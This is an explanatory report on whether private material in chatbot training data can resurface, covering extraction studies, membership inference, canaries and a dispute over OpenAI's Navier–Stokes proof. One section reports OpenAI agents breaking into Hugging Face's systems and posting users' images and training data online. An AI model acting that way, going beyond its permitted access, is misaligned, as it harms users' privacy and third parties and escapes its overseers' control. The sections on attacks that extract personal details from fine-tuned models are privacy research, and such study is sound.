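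An ordinary user can't cause this effect by chatting, because a chat doesn't change the weights. But users could encounter it unknowingly if a provider trained its next model on many questions about coatings, or if a chemical company fine-tuned a model on its own documents and offered it to customers. In either case, a recipe that the earlier model never output might start to appear. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes a similar effect, in which email addresses that nobody could extract from a model became extractable after it trained on other, similar text. So a test that finds no secret in one version of a model doesn't guarantee that the next version is safe.

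An outsider might also deliberately fine-tune a model to bring out what it has stored. Li and colleagues' method requires permission to fine-tune the model and access to its token probabilities. The probabilities may not be essential, since GPT-2 Medium still produced 53 correct addresses when the researchers picked its guesses at random. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their commercial models, which is how Liu and colleagues got GPT-4o to reproduce passages from novels. This goes beyond ordinary prompting, though, and a customer would need a reason to go to the trouble.

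### Can the stranger recognise a secret?

Suppose the model gives the chemist's recipe to a rival engineer in a list with nine wrong suggestions. Asking again and looking for the most common answer doesn't help much. When Gekhman and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each factual question, the correct answer appeared at least once for 44 per cent of the questions. The most common answer was correct for only 22 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the model's single most likely answer. Choosing with their classifier, which had access to the model's internals, raised this to only 24 per cent.

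The engineer could ask the model whether a suggestion is correct, but this is also unreliable. On the question about the Volvo bus, Gemma assigned a 98 per cent probability of being true to both the right answer and the wrong answer "BMW Group". Checking the facts in the model's reasoning would help somewhat, but even when all of them were correct, Gemini got most of the hard questions wrong.

A model's list of invented personal details may contain a few real ones. When Luo and colleagues asked their models to list personal email addresses or phone numbers, without naming anyone, fewer than 1 per cent of the results matched real ones in the training data. Some of the addresses were generic, such as those beginning with "info". A reader could not tell from the text alone which entries were real.

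An engineer who can't tell which suggestion is right can still test them all, and a shortlist may save a lot of time. If there are 1,000 possible additives and each takes a week to test, testing every additive would take about 19 years, while testing a list of 50 that includes the secret one would take less than a year.

A business plan is harder to confirm. If the rival asks what the chemist's firm will launch next and the model names a marine coating, no laboratory test can show whether this is true. The rival would have to look for supporting evidence, such as job advertisements or orders from suppliers. Someone who already suspects a marine coating might take the answer as confirmation, but the model may have given it only because such firms often sell them.

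## Have private conversations used in training ever come back out?

None of the best-known public cases shows a chatbot reproducing someone's private conversation from its weights for a stranger. In most of them, the material either leaked by another route or was entered into a chatbot but never shown to have resurfaced. Researchers have recovered personal details from models fine-tuned on simulated conversations, but they had more access than a normal user.

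| Case | What went in | What came out | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Luda, 2021 | Billions of private KakaoTalk messages | Real messages as replies, allegedly including addresses and bank details | A database of stored replies |
| Samsung, 2023 | Source code that staff pasted into ChatGPT | Nothing shown | None shown |
| Amazon, 2023 | Possibly internal material | Answers that a company lawyer thought resembled it | Unknown |
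| Code assistants | Code containing passwords and keys | Some of those passwords and keys | Weights |
| Search caches | Private code | The same code | Retrieval |
| Shared links | Conversations that users shared | The same conversations | Search engines |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Images that users gave ChatGPT | Images, in 53 instances | Agents that could reach the training data |

### Lee Luda

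Lee Luda, also called Iruda, was a Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month, then caused a scandal in January 2021 with racist and homophobic replies. People also said it leaked personal details such as addresses and bank accounts. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) traces those details to the messages used in its training.

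The Korean privacy regulator's findings suggest a different source. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the developer, ScatterLab, had collected KakaoTalk messages through two of its other apps. It used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people to train the chatbot's model, without deleting or encrypting their names, phone numbers and addresses. It also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, and programmed the chatbot to answer by picking one of those messages.

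Every reply was therefore a message a real woman had once typed to somebody else. If a reply contained a real address, the software had retrieved it from the database, and the weights had at most helped choose the reply. ScatterLab could have stopped a particular message from resurfacing by deleting it from the database, which would not work for a message that a model has memorized.

In April 2021 the regulator fined ScatterLab 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations. The Future of Privacy Forum and Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* describe violations in how the company collected, used, kept and published the messages. For example, the regulator decided that users had not agreed to have their messages used for a chatbot just by logging in to apps whose terms mentioned "new service development". Neither account mentions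 a finding that the chatbot revealed anyone's details in conversation.

The regulator did find that ScatterLab had published private messages on GitHub, where anyone could read them without using the chatbot. From October 2019 to January 2021, the company's files there included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. These contained 22 first names and 34 locations, and showed whether some people were friends or lovers.

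### Samsung and Amazon

In one of the two 2023 cases that come up most often in discussions of this risk, Samsung staff pasted source code into ChatGPT. The incident shows that employees will give a chatbot valuable company secrets, and the code did reach OpenAI. People feared that a later model would reveal it to someone else, but the incident provides no evidence that one did.

In the other, a lawyer at Amazon warned that ChatGPT's answers resembled internal material. This is closer to evidence of a leak because it concerns ChatGPT's output. But the resemblance could have several causes. Amazon's staff may have pasted the material into ChatGPT, similar text may already have been public, or the model may have produced a standard answer to a standard question. The warning alone doesn't show which is right. Someone would have to compare the answer with the internal document, check whether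 anything like it was public, and establish that the material reached OpenAI before the model's training ended.

It was still reasonable for a lawyer to advise a company to tell its staff to keep secrets out of a chatbot. Doing so takes little effort, and a company that waited for proof would be acting after the leak.

### Passwords and keys from code assistants

Code assistants provide better evidence that secrets can come out of the weights. Programmers sometimes write passwords or API keys directly into their code. *Your code secret belongs to me*, a study cited in *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), found that code completion tools can memorize these hard-coded credentials.

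Credentials are unusually easy to extract, because the line before a key often looks similar in thousands of programs. If a model produces a working key, it is almost certainly not a lucky guess, because a key made of 20 random letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values. A key that no longer works may also be memorized, since its owner may have cancelled it. To confirm that, a researcher has to find the key in the training data, because models also generate fake keys.

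However, this is weaker evidence about private conversations, because code assistants are trained on a great deal of public code, and a credential that comes out may be one that a programmer had already published by mistake. It still shows that if someone pastes a settings file into a chatbot and the file enters training, the model can store this kind of secret and reproduce it.

### Search caches and shared links

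AI assistants have also given out private code that they found in a search engine's cache, which is its stored copy of pages it has visited. If a programmer briefly makes a code repository public, the search engine may copy it, and an assistant that searches the cache can still find the old version after the repository is private again. The answer looks the same as one from the model's weights, so a company might wrongly blame the weights and wait for a new model, leaving the copy available, when clearing the cache would remove the code.

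Shared conversations have caused similar confusion. In 2023, private conversations with Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, appeared in Google's search results. Nezhad and colleagues note that reports later linked this to Bard's sharing feature. As with the ChatGPT conversations that Google indexed, the search engine had found the conversations on web pages, so they could appear without a model memorizing them.

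### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images online. It had found 53 instances of agents putting images on hosting sites at unlisted links. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the images came from users who had not opted out of training. Business customers' images would have been at risk only if an administrator had opted in.

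OpenAI had kept these images and set them aside for training, as must happen before an image can leak through a model's weights. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that the agents apparently got them straight from the training data. The agents could copy the files, so no model had to memorize an image or reconstruct it from its weights.

According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), OpenAI said that agents in its research environment sent out training and evaluation data while using other companies' online services. This happened before OpenAI introduced new safeguards. The company said the vast majority of the data did not come from users.

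OpenAI found the images during a wider review of its agents' behaviour, which it began after some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning strategies their developers did not intend. It is unclear whether the images were part of the same incident.

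OpenAI also has not said whether the images show real people or where the agents posted them. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) adds that the 53 cases might be 53 images or 53 users with several images each. OpenAI said it had removed most of the images and was working on the rest.

The images had been through a filter meant to break the link to their owners. OpenAI therefore cannot identify the people affected or warn them directly, according to Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026). If the chemist had uploaded a photograph of her handwritten recipe, the filter might have protected her name, but OpenAI could not have told her that the recipe was online.

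### Recovering details from a model trained on conversations

These incidents don't show whether a stranger could extract personal details from a model that a provider had fine-tuned on users' conversations. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested this in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, published in May. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and had a Llama model extend each one into a longer conversation. In the added parts, the user might ask for help with an email to a doctor or for the nearest hospital. The names, email addresses, cities and dates of birth were all invented, so a model could not have learned these people's details in pre-training.

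Furukawa and Oprea made sure the details appeared in the assistant's replies, because this kind of fine-tuning normally trains a model to predict only the replies. In many real conversations, including the chemist's, the assistant's replies would also contain such details.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights, and used the version trained for five passes through the data. Their attacker knows a person's name and can see the probability the model assigns each token, but can't see the weights. The attacker types the start of a sentence, such as "The date of birth of" followed by the name, and searches for the most probable endings.

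A big city may be a probable ending whoever the person is. For cities and dates of birth, the attacker therefore compares each leading candidate C with a prompt that leaves the person out:

score(C) = log P(C | prompt with the name) − log P(C | prompt without it)

Suppose the model gives Chicago a probability of 2 per cent with or without the name, so Chicago scores zero. If the name raises Boise from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, Boise ranks higher, even though it is still less probable.

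An attacker who had only a name from the medical conversations could find the correct email address within 50 guesses 15.9 per cent of the time. Before fine-tuning, the rate was already 7.9 per cent, because many addresses can be guessed from a name, so about half of the hits might have happened without fine-tuning.

Dates of birth hardly leaked. The correct date was in the top 50 only 0.19 per cent of the time. If dates of birth are spread over 60 years, or about 22,000 possible dates, 50 random guesses would include the right one about 0.23 per cent of the time.

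The attacker did better with more information. The table shows how often the correct city was in the top 50 guesses for the medical conversations. It excludes New York and Los Angeles because the model produced them for almost everyone.

| What the attacker knew besides the name | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| A few keywords about the symptoms | 12.2% | 19.8% |
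| A short summary of the symptoms | 12.1% | 20.0% |
| Age, gender and similar facts | 12.4% | 20.9% |
| The subject and format of the training conversations | 7.6% | 22.3% |
| The whole conversation with personal details removed | 8.0% | 22.6% |

An attacker who knew only the general format of the training conversations did about as well as one who had the person's whole conversation with the details removed. This is worrying because the general format of chatbot conversations is widely known.

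Access to probabilities made a large difference. Furukawa and Oprea also tried ordinary random sampling, in which the attacker collects different answers. Given only a name, this found the correct email address within 50 guesses 4 per cent of the time, about a quarter of the rate with their own method. Someone using a normal chatbot would be closer to the random-sampling attacker, and would have no list of correct addresses to check guesses against.

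The result also holds for a closed model. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the medical conversations and attacked it through its API, which returns the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens at each step. Fine-tuning raised the success rate for email addresses from 5.5 to 13.2 per cent. It also had a greater effect on the larger of two Qwen models. When the attacker had a summary of the symptoms and five guesses, fine-tuning raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points in the 7-billion-weight model and by 13.8 points in the one twice as large.

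For the chemist, the dates of birth are probably the better comparison, because the additive is no easier to guess from her firm's name than a birthday is from a person's name. That suggests a stranger who knows only the firm would learn little from the model. But the details in this experiment were incidental to conversations about illness or legal trouble, whereas her recipe is the main subject of her chat. A rival with the same coating problem could describe that problem closely without having seen her notes. The experiment also used small datasets, while a large provider would mix her chat with far more material.

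### Why so few cases are public

If a model gave the chemist's recipe to a rival, the chemist would not see the conversation. The rival would see a suggestion about an additive and have no reason to think it was anyone's secret. A rival who did suspect this would lose an advantage by reporting it.

Some owners of confidential material would not know they had sent it. Nezhad and colleagues watched ten computer science students use a simulated ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and searching long documents, with personal details scattered through the text. The students mostly concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy until the researchers added a panel that pointed out these details. Someone who doesn't notice a password in a long document they paste in will not later check whether a model repeats it.

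The provider is in a better position because it can search its logs and compare answers with its training data, but it has to look. OpenAI's agents posted users' images without the company's knowledge, as CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026) reports, and the company found them only after the Hugging Face break-in led it to search petabytes of logs. Those images were complete files on outside websites, and a recipe in the middle of a helpful answer would be much harder to spot.

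If models had leaked 1,000 secrets from their weights, and each leak had a one-in-10,000 chance of someone noticing it, proving it and making it public, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance of no public case. Someone who began by thinking that 1,000 leaks and no leaks were equally likely should lower the probability of 1,000 leaks only from 50 to about 48 per cent after learning that there are no public cases. These numbers are invented, but they show that the absence of public cases is weak evidence against leaks when detection is rare.

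The lack of public cases is stronger evidence against leaks of some secrets than of others. A working API key or a page of a named firm's contract would startle the person who received it, and people have been quick to blame training even when the source was a database or a shared link. With hundreds of millions of people using chatbots, frequent leaks of such secrets through training would probably have produced a clear public case by now.

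The leak of an idea is much less likely to be detected. The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was possible because OpenAI published its result, and the mathematicians who suspected that their drafts had contributed could examine it. A coatings firm that got a recipe from a chatbot would probably never publish it.

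## How could anyone show that an output came from private material?

The most reliable proof comes from a random marker that a document's owner hides in it before sharing it. If a model later gives that marker a far higher probability than other markers the owner could have chosen, the model almost certainly trained on the document. Without a marker, an outsider can rarely prove much from a model's answers unless the model repeats a long passage or an odd detail. The provider could settle many more cases, because it has the chat logs, the training data and the means to retrain the model.

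Even proof that the chemist's notes were in the training data would not show that the answer a rival received came from them. The model might have trained on the notes, kept nothing usable, and suggested the additive because of a published article.

### Canaries and exposure

A canary is a unique made-up string that somebody places in training data to test whether a model memorizes it. Suppose the chemist adds a batch number to her notes and picks its six digits at random. After training, a tester ranks all million possible numbers by the probability the model gives them in that position. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, define the canary's exposure as:

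exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

If her number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 20 bits. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10 bits. If the model wasn't trained on the number, its rank would be random, and its exposure would be more than 1 bit only about half the time.

Exposure can reveal memorization that doesn't show up in a model's answers. Carlini's team added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to the training data of a small model. The trained model ranked that number first among a billion candidates and made it about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a user who typed those words would probably not have seen the number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure on fine-tuned models because it can detect slight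 increases in probability even when the generated text shows no memorization.

Google used canaries to test Smart Compose, an email tool that suggests how to finish sentences and was trained on the emails of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues inserted the canaries, which were random word sequences, between one and 10,000 times among more than a billion training sequences. The rarest canaries left no measurable trace. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10 bits, far too little to extract the canary.

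A canary also lets someone calculate the risk of a false accusation. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, show that if the canary was not in a model's training data, the chance that the canary ranks among the top k of N candidates is at most k/N. For the chemist's batch number, which ranked first, that limit is one in a million. The calculation holds only if she chose the number at random and it didn't spread to other documents. She would also need a dated record of her choice, or the provider could accuse her of picking the number after seeing the model's ranking.

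The recipe itself can't serve as a canary. The chemist chose 143 degrees because it works, so a model trained on other chemistry texts might rank 143 highly even if her notes were never in its training data.

A provider's filters could also remove the canary and leave the recipe. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, might flag a batch number as an account number. A canary made of randomly chosen ordinary words, such as a nickname for the sample, would be more likely to pass the filter.

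### Copyright traps

Mapmakers have long added fictitious streets to their maps, and dictionary publishers have added invented words, to catch people who copy their work. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to books by inserting computer-generated sentences into thousands of public-domain titles. The books then went into the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights.

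AUC measures how well a test detects the traps. It is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen trap from the training data as more likely to have been trained on than a randomly chosen trap that was left out. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Traps that appeared 100 times in a book were undetectable. Traps of 100 tokens that appeared 1,000 times reached an AUC of 0.75, and those with the strangest wording were the easiest to detect.

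A website can hide a thousand copies of a nonsense sentence in the code of its pages, but in a book they would ruin the text for readers. A developer that deletes duplicates might remove the copies, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting copies that differ slightly from one another. Publishers can also watermark text by favouring certain words according to a secret pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that such a pattern can be detected in a model even if only 5 per cent of its training text carried it.

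Most of these markers depend on wording, but *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) uses canaries that steer a text towards particular topics, and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing. It takes the strength of its canaries from earlier research on membership inference, so this result is weaker evidence than a test on a newly trained model.

For the chemist, a trap that needs 1,000 copies is impractical. Fewer copies might be enough if the provider uses her chats in post-training, but these experiments did not test that.

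### Membership inference

If the owner planted no marker in the material, they can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures the probability the model assigns to the text, which training on the text raises. But any English model assigns a high probability to a familiar line like "Mary had a little lamb", so stronger tests compare the model with reference models trained with and without the text.

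Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to see how well the strongest tests could do. The AUC stayed below 0.7 on models with up to 1 billion weights that were trained in the usual way. It rose when a model trained on the same texts several times, reaching 0.8 after ten passes.

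Of the 1,000 texts that the test flagged most strongly in one model, 713 had been in the training data and 287 had not, compared with an even split among all the texts tested. None of the 713 was practical to extract, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts. So a model can carry a detectable trace of a text that users are very unlikely to see in its output.

Tests that don't need reference models take less computation but are usually weaker. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.55 to 0.61 for several standard tests of this kind on fine-tuned models. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of texts outside the training data, they caught only about 2 per cent of the training texts.

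The tests work less well when a developer rewrites the text before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on original and paraphrased documents, then applied eight tests using the original wording. The table gives the average results for scientific papers.

| What the model trained on | AUC | Training texts caught, with 1% false alarms |
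|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 0.68 | 6% |
| Paraphrases | 0.60 | 3% |
| Paraphrases without headings, names, numbers or dates | 0.55 | 1% |

In the last row, the test flags papers the model trained on no more often than papers it didn't, so a positive result is not evidence that the model trained on a paper. These figures are for models fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights. When Ertan and colleagues trained all the weights, the tests did better, but paraphrasing still weakened them.

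They argue that the models kept the knowledge even though the tests no longer detected it. Their direct evidence is modest. Other AI models gave the answers an average score of 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the originals and 52.8 after training on paraphrases. But Lee and colleagues' experiments with rewritten documents also support this. Membership inference is therefore better at detecting wording than ideas, which makes it less useful to the chemist, who is mainly concerned about an idea.

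Some newer methods try to detect the owner's texts even if the developer rewrote them before training. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) searches for a way to rewrite the texts that resembles how the developer may have rewritten them. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) looks for the statistical patterns of a whole dataset and reports that they remain after paraphrasing. Both methods probably suit a publisher with thousands of documents better than a chemist with a page of notes.

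### Why a positive test can mislead

A test of whether a model trained on a particular text is convincing only if its false positive rate is known. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody outside the provider can establish this rate for a commercial model, because it depends on how the model would have behaved without training on the text. For comparison, testers often use documents too new to be in the training data, but these also mention newer events, and that alone may make the model predict them less well.

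Unpublished drafts are not a safe comparison either. Zhang's team imagine that J. K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about him. This problem is smaller for the chemist's notes, which nobody has reviewed. But Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag material that closely resembles a training example, so a textbook chapter on the same coating could cause a test to flag her notes even if the model never trained on them.

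Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, offer a partial answer. Their method compares suspect documents with others that were definitely left out of training, and limits the expected share of accusations that are false. This limit holds only if the model would respond to the comparison documents as it would to suspect documents it had not been trained on. Zhang's team say this condition is very hard to meet. A firm could meet it by withholding a random half of its reports from the provider, but few firms would plan that far ahead. The method also needs token probabilities and some documents known to have been in the training data.

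### Retraining without the document

The most direct test is to train the model again without the chemist's notes. Counterfactual memorization measures the difference that a document makes:

memorization of x = average score on x with x in training − average score on x without it

The score can be the probability of the exact text or how often an idea appears in the answers. Suppose a provider asks both versions how to make a coating last longer. Models trained with the notes give the recipe in 30 of every 1,000 answers, and models trained without them give it in 2, so the notes account for about 28 of the 30. This is the most direct test of the chemist's question because it also shows how often the model would give the recipe without training on the notes.

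Training models for comparison is usually too expensive. Wei and colleagues had to pre-train a second model for each comparison, and one pair is not enough to rule out chance. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for most of their tests. They found that a test could flag a text in one training run and miss it in another that differed only in random choices, such as the order of the data.

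Researchers reduce the cost by testing many documents at once. If each model trains on a random half of the documents, each document is in the training data of about half the models, so the same models can be used to test every document. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combines several experiments in a single pre-training run. If the notes entered only in post-training, a provider could also save money by starting from the existing pre-trained model and repeating only the later stages.

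### What counts as being in the training set

A model can also complete a passage after being retrained without any exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and found about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens that it could complete from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40 per cent of the passages.

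Near-duplicates explained most of this. For example, many web pages contain the same questions about a family's origin and crest, with only the surname changed. If the researchers deleted the page about one family, the model could still learn the passage from the others. When they deleted everything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, which removed almost a third of the training data, the model still completed about 1 per cent of the passages. These were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

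The researchers then fine-tuned models on garbled copies of texts too recent to have been in the models' original training data. They replaced many of the tokens at random in some copies and switched letters between upper and lower case in others. Many of the models could then produce the original text, although they had never been trained on an intact copy.

A provider could therefore truthfully say that the chemist's document was not in the training set even though the model had learned its contents. The provider might have deleted her final report but trained on an earlier draft or a rewritten version. A useful answer to her complaint would have to cover drafts, paraphrases and text generated from her chats. Even if the model recited her notes, it might have learned them from a copy that a colleague posted online.

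A long verbatim match is still good evidence. Liu's team found near-duplicates in the training data in every case they investigated, and found no case in which a model had composed a long, unusual passage by chance.

### Tracing an output to training examples

A provider can search its training data for text that resembles an output. A search for identical strings is fast but would miss a paraphrase of the chemist's notes. Searching by meaning catches more, as Barbero and colleagues found, but also produces more coincidental matches. Because of the cost, Liu and colleagues searched for near-duplicates of only a few of their passages.

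If the search finds her notes, that proves they were available to the model, but the answer may still have come from elsewhere. Influence methods try to estimate how much her notes contributed to the answer without retraining the model. They calculate how training on a particular example shifts the weights, and whether that shift makes the output more probable. The result is approximate and can split the influence among many similar documents. These methods also need the weights and the training data, which commercial providers keep private.

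### Coincidence and the odd detail

Suppose a rival's chatbot recommends the chemist's additive. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model learned it from her notes:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(match if learned from the notes) / P(match otherwise)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before seeing the answer a judge gives a 1 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the model learned the recipe from the notes. The model would have a 50 per cent chance of naming the additive if it had learned from the notes, and a 20 per cent chance if it had not, because published research points the same way. If the answer names the additive, the judge should multiply the odds by 2.5, which raises the probability only to about 2.5 per cent.

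Now suppose the chemist made a typing error, writing that the mixture needs stirring for 71 minutes when she meant 17, and the chatbot also says 71. If the model learned from her notes, the chance that it repeats the error along with the additive is 40 per cent. If not, the chance of 71 is one in 1,000. The calculation becomes:

(1/99) × (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.001) = (1/99) × 1,000 ≈ 10

Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of about 91 per cent. The error is strong evidence because chemistry gives no reason for it. The same applies to an odd constant in code or an unnecessary step in a proof. People often discover good methods independently, so the most valuable part of a secret may be the least useful for proving where an answer came from.

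The firm also has to disclose how many answers it searched. With these numbers, a model that was not trained on the private material would give the additive and the error together in one answer in 5,000. If the firm collected 1,000 answers from such a model, it would have an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one such coincidence.

A shared mistake links the answer to the notes, but does not prove that the answer came from the model's weights. An employee may have posted the notes on a website that the chatbot searched, or the rival may have pasted a stolen copy into the same chat. The tester should turn off web search and saved memory and ask again in a new chat.

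### What an outsider can test

The main obstacle for an outsider is getting the model's token probabilities. Most of the tests need the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies, but chatbots usually show only their answers, and some APIs return only a few of the most probable tokens at each step.

| Test | What it needs | Can an outsider run it by ordinary prompting? |
|---|---|---|
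| Looking for a planted or odd detail | A record of the detail | Yes, if the model gives it out |
| Verbatim completion | The original text | Yes, though the model may refuse |
| Multiple-choice quiz | The original text and paraphrases | Yes |
| Exposure of a canary | A planted canary and token probabilities | No |
| Standard membership inference | Token probabilities and suitable comparison texts | No |
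| Retraining without the document | The training data and a great deal of computing power | No |
| Searching the training data | The training data | No |

*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the quiz, in which a tester shows a model a passage from a book alongside paraphrases and asks which is the original. When testers could see only a model's answers, the quiz identified suspect books with an average accuracy of 72 per cent. But the comparison books were published after the models' training, so the quiz faces the same objection as other tests that rely on newer documents. It also shows only whether a model recognises the original wording.

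The chemist would have to paste her secret into the chatbot again to run the quiz or a completion test. She should use an account that the provider excludes from training, because otherwise a model could be trained on what she pastes.

A court or regulator has better evidence if it can obtain the provider's records. The dates alone may settle the matter, since a model that finished training before she sent her notes can't have learned from them. If it finished later, an investigator would need to know whether the provider kept the chat, chose it for training, and made any rewritten copies. Ertan and colleagues point out that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model. In the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, outsiders had no way to audit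 where the model's ideas came from, according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026).

Privacy measures can make such an investigation harder. If the provider has de-identified the chemist's chat, nobody can find it by looking up her account, although a search for the additive might still work. If she deletes the chat as soon as she becomes worried, the provider may no longer have a copy, so she should save her own dated copy before deleting anything.

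## Did private drafts help OpenAI's model solve the Navier–Stokes problem?

The drafts may have helped, but nobody has shown that they did. Two mathematicians put their unpublished drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, for most of a year, and a new OpenAI model then solved a closely related problem by a similar method. OpenAI says that nothing one of them typed into Codex in the last two months could have influenced the model, but that statement doesn't cover the earlier months. The model could also have found the method in published papers, and OpenAI admits that a rumour prompted it to start work on the problem.

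### The problem and the method

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The Euler equations are a simpler version for fluids without viscosity, or internal friction, and researchers often work on the two in parallel.

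A blowup can be forced or unforced. In a forced blowup, an outside force acts on the fluid, and that force must be smooth so that the singularity can't simply be built into it. The official problem has four versions, A to D. A and B say that flows stay smooth, while C and D say that they can break down when a smooth force acts on them.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, developed the method at the centre of the dispute. Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains it with a general equation N(u) = f, in which u is the flow, f is the outside force and N stands for the laws of motion. Start with a smooth flow u₁ that needs a force f₁, and add finer ripples u₂:

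N(u₁ + u₂) = f₁ + f₂

The ripples should be relatively large but need only a tiny extra force f₂. If a mathematician can keep adding finer and finer ripples this way, the flow blows up in the limit while the force stays well behaved.

By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used such layers to make a version of the Euler equations blow up, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The force for each layer was smooth, but the total force was rough, which the prize rules don't allow. The remaining step was to keep the total force smooth.

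### From the first drafts to two announcements

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this method as a private project. They worked on it for almost a year with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had their breakthrough on 15 August 2026, according to Willison. A week later they had verified a proof for the Euler equations in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. Buckmaster called the first version the most horrendous he had ever read, so they held it back while they rewrote it.

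OpenAI says it began training its new model on 28 August, 13 days after the breakthrough. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems and decided to try the model on all the open ones. They ran it as a system of agents that could execute code, read a stored copy of the web and message one another. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem.

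About 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex to share each group's most useful findings with the others. Partway through, it switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch, a group of around 10,000 agents had a proof.

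Buckmaster spoke twice on 6 September with OpenAI staff, including Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics team. They told him that the model had proved a forced blowup for Navier–Stokes. The talks broke down over how to publish the two teams' results. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked to leave Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations against him "false and inflammatory" in a post collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026).

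Buckmaster and Alpöge published their unfinished papers just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proof the next day. The table lists the two teams' main blowup results, including two from November.

| Announced in 2026 | Team | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Euler | Smooth |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Euler | None |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |
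| 20 November | Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu | Euler | None |
| 20 November | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Navier–Stokes | None |

### What each side said about the data

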